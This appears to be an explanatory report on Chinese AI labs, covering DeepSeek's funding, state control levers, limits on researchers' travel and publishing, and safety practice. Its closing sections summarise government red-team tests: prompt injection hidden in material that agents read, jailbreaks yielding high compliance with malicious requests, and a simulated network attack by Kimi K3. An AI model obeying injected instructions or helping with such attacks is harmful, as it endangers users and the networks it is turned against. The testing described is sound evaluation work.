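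After a short pause, the talks had reopened by 5 August with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). 动察Beating adds that some of the July candidates never heard that the talks had resumed. The round closed in October at roughly $15 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

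### More state money, hardly any more votes

State investors' share rose from 2% of the first round to about 27% of the second, according to a summary of The Information's reporting published by the Chinese technology site 智东西. China Life and two large securities firms joined China Mobile and China Telecom. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the investors' money again went into a partnership without votes in DeepSeek. Liang's firm manages this partnership too.

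The national AI fund reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan, and it appears from the registry to have bought directly again. The fund is not among the 31 partners that 杨 lists, and the new partnership took slightly less than all of the new capital. The remainder equals about 0.16% of DeepSeek, which is what 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. If the fund bought that remainder, its direct stake is now about 0.4%.

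On these figures, the state has an economic interest of nearly 5% in DeepSeek and votes on less than a tenth of that. Liang sold a sixth of the company in the round, but his firm votes those shares, and his voting power may even have increased. Before the round he controlled at least 83.5% of the votes, with at least 75% from his own holdings and 8.5% as manager of the first partnership. Afterwards he controlled at least 86%, with at least 62% from his own holdings and about 24% from the two partnerships.

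State investors had to accept these terms or stay out. One stayed out because its own rules barred it from entering such a structure, a person involved told 杨. Other investors who asked for better terms found no room to negotiate. 动察Beating reports that in the first round, a state-backed fund sent someone to executives at Liang's hedge fund with an offer of 3 billion yuan and received only a company email address in reply. These accounts all come from unnamed people, but they are consistent with the registry.

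### Special management shares

A state body can gain real influence from a small stake if the shares carry special rights. A special management share, or golden share, is a stake, often about 1%, that comes with a board seat or a veto. The Communist Party's 2013 reform programme proposed such shares for state media companies that were converting into ordinary businesses. The internet regulator's 2017 rules on online news services provided for them at qualifying news providers. Both texts are about media, and neither gives the state a general right to a special share in an AI developer.

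The social network Weibo is the best-documented case because it is listed in the United States and has to describe the state's stake in its annual reports. In 2020, an entity under the China Internet Investment Fund paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weibo's main Chinese operating company. The entity can appoint one of the company's three directors and veto certain decisions on content and future financing.

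ByteDance, which trains its own frontier models, accepted a similar arrangement in 2021. Reuters reported that August that a state-owned entity had bought 1% of one of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to name a director. The subsidiary held some of the licences for the company's video and news apps, so the arrangement probably had more to do with content than with models.

The China Internet Investment Fund also owns shares in ShengShu, the video-model company. A list of investors does not show whether a holding has special rights, which a company would normally set out in its charter or a shareholders' agreement. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek reportedly carries a vote and the freedom to sell, but no board seat or veto, so on that evidence it is an ordinary small shareholding.

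### Party organisations

China's Company Law requires every company to provide the conditions for a Communist Party organisation to operate, and the Party's charter calls for one wherever at least three full members work. By the Party's own count, 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017.

A Party organisation's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the Party charter gives the Party committee a leading role, and the committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the charter gives the Party organisation the job of guiding and supervising compliance with the law, leading the trade union and promoting the company's healthy development, but no vote on which model to train.

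In April 2018, China's broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app. Zhang Yiming, the company's founder, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen Party work inside the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The regulator obtained these promises through its power to close the app, and the Party organisation gave officials a permanent channel into the company.

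### Licences

A lab needs official clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion. In practice, regulators have treated these requirements as an approval process. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies, including Baidu, Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax, received clearance.

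Delay alone gives officials strong leverage over a young company, which loses users to competitors every month it waits. But the measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so officials can use these rules to delay a product but not the training of the model behind it.

### Manus and the approval of foreign deals

The AI-agent company Manus had already left China when the Chinese government blocked its sale to Meta. A Chinese entrepreneur founded it in 2022, and it moved to Singapore in July 2025. Meta completed the purchase that December, according to Caixin (2026).

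On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-line announcement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The commission acted under rules on security review of foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) says this was probably the first publicly reported ban under those rules on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. The Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final, so a company can do little but comply.

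The order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the Singapore registration. On this view, officials may still have authority over a company if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from the mainland or keep ties to it. The state also had power over the people involved, since the two co-founders had been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

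The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus would be hard to carry out, because Meta had already paid and absorbed Manus's staff. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that it was still unresolved how a divestiture would work. Other founders could already see from the order that moving to Singapore does not free a Chinese lab to sell itself to an American buyer. Around the same time, officials also told several labs to get clearance before taking American money.

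### The proposed export controls

China has controlled technology exports for decades through a catalogue issued under its Foreign Trade Law. Companies need a licence to export technology in the catalogue's restricted section. The government added personalised recommendation algorithms to that section in August 2020, just as ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from Washington. ByteDance said it would comply, so a buyer could not get TikTok's main technology without Beijing's consent.

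On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

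The draft rules would most affect labs that keep their best models private and want to run them on servers abroad. Labs that publish their model weights, as DeepSeek does, would be less affected. The rules would also give officials firmer grounds to stop a company from moving unpublished research to a foreign affiliate. MiroMind faced only an informal warning when it put its AGI research in Singapore in January 2026.

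### Arms of the state or founders' companies?

One reading of these powers is that every Chinese lab is in effect an arm of the state, and that who owns its shares hardly matters. No lab can launch a chatbot, sell itself abroad or list its shares without official consent. Officials rarely have to explain a refusal, and the Manus order came after the buyer had paid. A founder who knows this will avoid whatever might provoke a refusal, so the state can get its way without giving an order.

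Nearly all the documented uses of state control over private labs are prohibitions or conditions. Officials closed an app, held back chatbots until they had passed a review, and cancelled a sale. In none of these cases did an official choose a lab's research programme. According to a source who spoke to Jiang, Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will do anything that makes its models more intelligent and has no interest in anything else. He also said that the company would put research ahead of short-term profit and keep developing open-source models. If the state ran DeepSeek, it would probably have asked for more help with factories and public services, which its AI plans emphasise.

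Informal pressure leaves few records, so a lack of documented orders is only moderate evidence that there were none. In the closest case to a documented order, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. Officials apparently could persuade DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips but could not make it keep training on them when they performed worse.

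A year later, DeepSeek was moving toward Huawei chips anyway. 动察Beating reports plans for a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of them, where training could begin by the end of 2026. It also reports that DeepSeek was still looking for more Nvidia chips. The change could reflect official wishes, but American export controls would push the company the same way. According to 智东西, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose during the second round from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries.

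The evidence suggests that the state controls some of a private lab's decisions and the founders control others. Without owning shares, the state can stop a lab from leaving the country, selling to foreigners or offering a product that officials dislike. Founders decide what to train and whom to hire, and at DeepSeek the founder also decides which state funds may invest. That freedom depends on official tolerance, and a lab needs more tolerance as it grows. DeepSeek needed little from regulators when it funded itself and only did research, but to list in Shanghai it would need the stock exchange to approve its application and the securities regulator to register it.

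## How free are researchers to choose, publish and discuss their work?

Chinese AI researchers publish a lot, and at some companies they have considerable say over what they work on. But a growing number of the best-known researchers need permission to leave the country. Research independence is easier to judge in parts: who chooses the question, what researchers can publish, whether they can travel and work with foreigners, whether they have money at stake in the results, and whether they can disagree in public. The state is only one source of pressure. Companies keep secrets from competitors, and American sanctions affect who can publish where.

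### Choosing the question

The state mostly steers research by paying for it. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, lets applicants to its General Program pick their own topics. A typical grant is about 500,000 yuan over four years. The foundation also runs targeted programmes, including one since 2022 on why deep learning works and how to make AI easier to interpret. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for such theory, so the programme probably widens researchers' choices.

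A university group that wants to train a large language model has far less choice. DeepSeek valued the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, or roughly 39 million yuan. Paying for that run would take almost 80 General Program grants.

Companies also fund university research, and some choose the topics. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) describes grants from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (a scholarly society) and Ant Group, the payments company that owns part of Zhipu. Each project gets 300,000 yuan for one year and may receive further support if the collaboration goes well. That is more than twice the yearly value of a General Program grant, but General Program grants last much longer. Applicants must be full-time academics and members of the association, and they choose from a list of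 26 topics.

Although the programme has AGI in its name, many of its topics are close to Ant's business or to routine engineering, such as AI agents that bid for advertising, precise analysis of financial figures, and faster data storage. Others would interest academics anywhere, such as agents that improve themselves and ways to test whether an agent stays under control. Academics who take the money can choose their methods but have little choice of question. NYU Shanghai's notice includes no terms on who owns the results or whether Ant can delay a paper. Those terms could affect a researcher's independence more than the list of topics does.

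### What labs publish and what they keep back

Several Chinese labs release model weights and long technical papers, which the leading American companies rarely do for their best models. The table compares four releases.

| Developer and model | Published | Kept back | Public money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 (December 2024, January 2025) | Weights, detailed papers, later some of its software for using chips efficiently | Training data; cost of earlier experiments | None known |
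| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | Weights, technical paper | Training data | Eight local-government-backed funds |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | Weights of most models, technical paper | Weights of the largest model, Qwen3-Max; training data | No leading state investor |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternVL3 (April 2025) | Weights, code, a large amount of training data | Comparatively little | State institute |

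State money has not obviously made labs more secretive. The state institute in this group is the most open, and Zhipu became more open after the cities invested. In January 2024 Zhipu kept the weights of its flagship GLM-4 private. Eighteen months later, with eight public funds among its shareholders, it let anyone download GLM-4.5. The cities' investment probably wasn't the reason, because Moonshot and Baidu also began releasing their main models in mid-2025, a few months after DeepSeek won worldwide attention by giving its models away.

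It is too early to run the same test on DeepSeek, because all seven papers in Zegart and Johnston's study were out by June 2026, when the company's first outside investors joined. Liang Wenfeng has promised to keep releasing open models, but the promise is not binding.

The labs withhold information mostly for commercial and legal reasons. Training data is expensive to assemble, useful to competitors and a possible source of copyright claims. American export controls also discourage Chinese labs from discussing their chips, since the details can attract attention in Washington. DeepSeek disclosed more when the journal Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025. Reviewers had asked for more about the training data and safety, and DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplementary material that it had used Nvidia's A100 chips in early experiments.

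China's proposed export controls would exempt public technology, which could encourage labs to publish early. But labs might hesitate to share unpublished work with colleagues abroad.

### Does company money free researchers?

Companies arguably give researchers more freedom than grant committees do. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's staff could use its computing cluster without asking for approval. He said that one of the company's best-known methods, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, began with a young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. A grant committee would have wanted a proposal first, and the researcher might have waited a year for an answer.

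Open weights give outsiders some of this freedom. A university group can download a model, change it and publish the results without anyone's permission. Naive AI built its first product this way.

The argument works well for people who want to improve language models, but much less well for people who want to try something else, such as Zhu Songchun, whose institute, BIGAI, has public sponsors. Company money can also come with its own committee, as Ant's grants do.

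Open weights let outsiders measure how a model behaves, but without the training data they can't retrain it with some of the data removed to find out why it behaves that way. Many university groups also lack the servers that the largest models need. Liang's description of life at DeepSeek is an employer's account, from a time when he had no outside investors to answer to.

### Reported limits on travel

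The state puts its most direct pressure on individual researchers by limiting foreign travel, although most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. They also feared that the United States would detain executives to use in negotiations, as they believed had happened to a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) reported that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, but that there was no official ban. The Standard reported, in its article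 of the same title as Timsina's, that the State Council Information Office did not immediately comment.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before any foreign trip (*China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, The Edge Singapore). Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the limits covered. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its questions.

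Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that China has restricted travel by academics, public employees and executives of state companies for years. Extending the restrictions to private AI firms is new.

Accounts of confiscated passports are less consistent. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg in reporting that researchers must hand their passports to their employers, and it dates the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026. But the Bloomberg article that The Edge Singapore carried mentions employers holding passports only at state enterprises. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, so The Next Web's starting date is probably too late.

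In late September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the travel limits now also cover some families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, and officials plan to add more people over time, according to InternetUA. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing the same report, says that this isn't a total ban and that the rule may not apply to every restricted person's family.

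| Date | Reported or published limit | People covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval before any foreign trip | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
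| September 2026 | Approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

State ownership does not explain who is on the list. The reports about DeepSeek began more than a year before the national AI fund bought shares in the company, and Alibaba is a private company. A researcher at a lab with no state investor is just as likely to face these limits if officials consider the work important enough.

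### What the published rules allow

The September 2026 regulation is the only one of these limits whose text is public. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a citizen from leaving China if a breach of export-control or technology-trade rules could endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban, but it sets a range of six months to three years for people who commit offences abroad that harm national security.

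Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. They can skip this when it might affect national security, an exception that could easily cover AI exports. In the overseas cases, embassies check the facts and provincial governments can impose the ban (HRIC 2026, the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China).

The internet regulator said the regulation targets people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). An official question-and-answer text, published in translation by the trading platform Webull, lists the illegal transfer of technology overseas among the problems the regulation addresses, alongside gambling and telephone fraud. But Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official responsible for policy toward China, said the rules "legalize"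 border practices that previously had no legal basis and give enforcement agencies more discretion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

The regulation doesn't authorise the approval lists that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, conclude that it creates no general exit-approval system and that officials may use it to stop someone leaving the country only if there has been a violation, not solely because of the person's occupation or employer. The lists must therefore have another basis, such as unpublished instructions, company policy or an older law that lets central departments bar people who may endanger national security.

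Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal rules for approving travel, which they discuss for public officials, from a formal ban that border officers enforce. If the same distinction applies at private labs, a researcher who travels without approval might get past border officers but still be fired.

Even researchers who can travel have reasons to say less abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access or a laptop could transfer controlled technology across the border, and to review employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* says that separate foreign investment rules, in force since July 2026, also restrict sending technical staff across borders.

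Nobody has measured how much work these limits have prevented. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an RSIS researcher, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. The approval lists suggest the opposite for China's own elite, since fame puts a person at risk of being listed. Li argues more convincingly that papers still cross borders but the "tacit layer", the practical knowledge people share when they work together, stops moving. The Edge Singapore reports that ambitious engineers may have to decide earlier in their careers whether to leave China, so the labs could lose some of the people the limits aim to keep.

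### American sanctions and a conference boycott

A dispute over the NeurIPS conference shows how American sanctions and Chinese state pressure can together restrict researchers. In March 2026 the organisers announced that they would not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the rule affected several Chinese technology companies. The rule relied on a sanctions database that included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

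The organisers withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. They said they had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* dates their public response to 27 March.

By then the China Association for Science and Technology, a government-affiliated body, had stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend. It also said it would not count papers at the 2026 conference when judging future funding, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. At least six scholars publicly turned down senior reviewing roles, and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The Wire China found in April that the effects had outlasted the rule.

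Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* shows that the association justified its position partly by appealing to the independence of academic research. Its own penalty also limited that independence, because a Chinese researcher could submit a paper again but might get no credit for it from the association. The direct loss may be small, since the association is not China's main research funder, but a young academic applying for a job could reasonably worry that a university would do the same.

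American pressure on joint research has continued. In October 2026 the US Defense Department restricted research funding involving dozens of Chinese universities, according to CNA's *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). American academics who depend on the department's money now have a reason to avoid partners at those universities. China objected, and in the same week its commerce ministry opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. The US government imposes these restrictions, as it does the Entity List, and a Chinese lab would face them whether or not the Chinese government had invested in it.

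### Professors with shares and students with two bosses

A professor who owns part of a company can make money from decisions that are supposed to be academic, such as which results to publish or which project a student joins. Universities can have the same conflict of interest. Tsinghua has to approve its professors' outside roles, and both the university and its professor Tang Jie own shares in Zhipu.

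The 2018 code for university teachers from China's education ministry forbids unauthorised paid work that interferes with teaching. The ministry's 2020 code for graduate supervisors bars them from giving students tasks unrelated to study, research or public service, and from improperly delaying students' graduation. But training a company's model is research, so the 2020 code offers little protection to a student whose supervisor profits from the work.

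Researchers mostly disclose their financial interests only to their university. The public knows the size of Tang's stake from Zhipu's stock-exchange documents, but a professor at an unlisted company such as Naive AI doesn't have to publish anything comparable. Conferences fill some of the gap. NeurIPS requires authors to declare who funded a paper and any related financial interests, though it relies on them to be honest.

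Students also benefit from these arrangements. As a doctoral student, Wang Weiyun could work on InternVL at a state laboratory with far more computing power than most universities have. Wang later joined Dai Jifeng, a co-supervisor, at Naive AI. Nothing public suggests that anyone pressed Wang to do this. Still, a student would find it hard to refuse a project, or to publish results that embarrass a company, when the supervisor may soon be the employer. Disagreements over who owns the work can also complicate these ties, as in the MiroMind dispute.

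There is no documented case of a professor at one of the leading labs suppressing a result for profit. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to detect from outside.

### Disagreeing in public

Researchers can disagree openly about technology. Zhu Songchun has attacked the language-model approach and kept both his institute and his seat on the national political advisory body. At the conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua held in January 2026, Tang said the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of taking the lead within three to five years. Tang went on to train Zhipu's next flagship model, and Lin later received money from a Shanghai city fund.

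Some criticism of AI itself also seems to be acceptable. In November 2025 the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told the World Internet Conference, a state-organised event in Wuzhen, that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and expected it to threaten many jobs.

Against that background, the viral remarks about China's lag that social media users attributed to Liang in July 2026 were not especially daring. Fan and Li reported that he was frustrated over the leak, but commercial secrecy explains that frustration at least as well as political fear does.

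Criticising an employer looks riskier. In July 2025 a self-described member of the team behind Huawei's Pangu models published a long anonymous post accusing colleagues of copying other companies' models and presenting them as their own. Huawei's laboratory had already denied a similar accusation from outsiders, saying it had not built the model in question by further training someone else's. The anonymous post could not settle the technical question, though a public argument between named researchers might have.

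The best-known cases of punishment involve critics of government policy who don't build AI models. In 2024 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, posted on the social network Weibo comparing a planned national internet identity system to a monitoring device on everyone's online behaviour. The post disappeared, and the system came into force the following year. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at a state research institute, after he criticised Xi Jinping's handling of the economy in a private chat group.

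An AI researcher who knows of these cases has good reason to debate model design but avoid policy. The scholars who refused to review for NeurIPS took a public political position, but official bodies shared it. It is hard to find comparable public criticism of the travel limits from researchers subject to them, which fear could explain as easily as agreement.

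## What do these companies do about safety, and does state backing change it?

A Chinese company has to test its chatbot before the public can use it, but the required tests mostly cover content, such as political or discriminatory material. Companies largely set their own rules for more dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Zhipu, whose shareholders include eight local-government-backed funds, promised in 2024 to publish such rules but missed the deadline. State money has not visibly made the labs more careful, although there are too few labs to measure its effect.

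### The tests the law requires

The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI ban content that incites subversion, threatens national unity or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as violent, obscene and false material. Developers must also prevent discrimination, use lawful sources of training data and protect personal information. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the problem.

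China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned these duties into tests in a February 2024 technical document. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern political and social order, nine concern discrimination, seven concern individual rights such as privacy, five concern commercial misconduct such as revealing trade secrets, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

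The developer, or a tester it hires, writes at least 2,000 questions covering these risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and checks the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of improper questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions. Some of the legitimate questions are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

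A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. Two months earlier, China began requiring labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

A company can pass the tests partly by putting filters around its chatbot, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. The rules therefore do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which most leading Chinese labs release.

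### Dangerous abilities in official texts

In one sentence of its 2024 document, TC260 advises developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The document includes no test for any of these abilities.

TC260 published a broader AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revision covers loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision.

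None of these texts sets a level of ability at which a lab must stop training a model or keep its weights private. Some developers set such levels themselves in published safety frameworks, which cover the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

### Promises about severe risks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In these frameworks, they were to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

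Zhipu did not keep the promise. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no published framework from Zhipu in evidence collected until 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris summit. It also found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, but neither company had signed the commitments in Seoul.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open, and research the safety of advanced AI. The commitments set no risk thresholds or deadlines for publishing anything, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept them.

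DeepSeek's Nature paper on its R1 model came with a safety evaluation. This is a step toward the promised openness, but the evaluation appeared eight months after R1 became publicly available to download.

### The framework from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state institute, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. It covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, accidents, and wider harm to society.

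The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a "yellow line" and a higher "red line". A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line. No model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most had crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

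The cyberattack results date from the summer of 2025, and open models have since become much better at hacking. The framework is also voluntary, and almost a year after it appeared, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework of any kind.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The index converts their average scores to US letter grades, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table shows the three Chinese companies and Anthropic, the highest-scoring American lab.

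| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.47 (F) | 2.66 (C+) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The American company xAI scored 0.65 and the French company Mistral 0.33, both below Zhipu and Alibaba, so being Chinese doesn't by itself explain the low grades. Zhipu's grade had dropped from a D in the previous index, at the end of 2025, and DeepSeek's had dropped from a D to an F.

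The Future of Life Institute gives all three Chinese companies identically worded advice. It says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership, and calls leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity". But DeepSeek scored about half as high as the other two under the same regulations, so the companies' own choices must matter too.

Some indicators measure a company's relations with the institute as much as its safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Zhipu did and the other two did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Safety work that a company never describes in public also earns little credit. The panel did include a Chinese expert, Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, so its view of Chinese practice was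 not purely Western.

### American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. When evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

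CAISI has a stake in the comparison. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluations of foreign AI and its security risks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that the models lagged on cost and adoption, which have more to do with competition than with safety. The security tests are still useful because DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat them.

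Several later CAISI results measure ability more than safety. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A weaker model can do less damage, but its weakness doesn't show how careful its developer was.

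In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a well-run real network would be harder to break into.

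Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so the company could still have reconsidered.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable than the DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI used 31 publicly available attacks to try to hijack agents running on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used a jailbreak.

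GLM-5.2 behaved differently when the testers gave it hacking work without stating a malicious purpose. It had up to 300 turns on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their makers' filters switched on. The tests therefore didn't measure any filters Zhipu applies to its own service. This is reasonable for an open-weight model, because an attacker would also download it. CAISI adds that someone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals altogether.

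### GLM-5.3

Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, according to NIST. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work.

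Once someone downloads the model, the only safeguards that come with it are those trained into it. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

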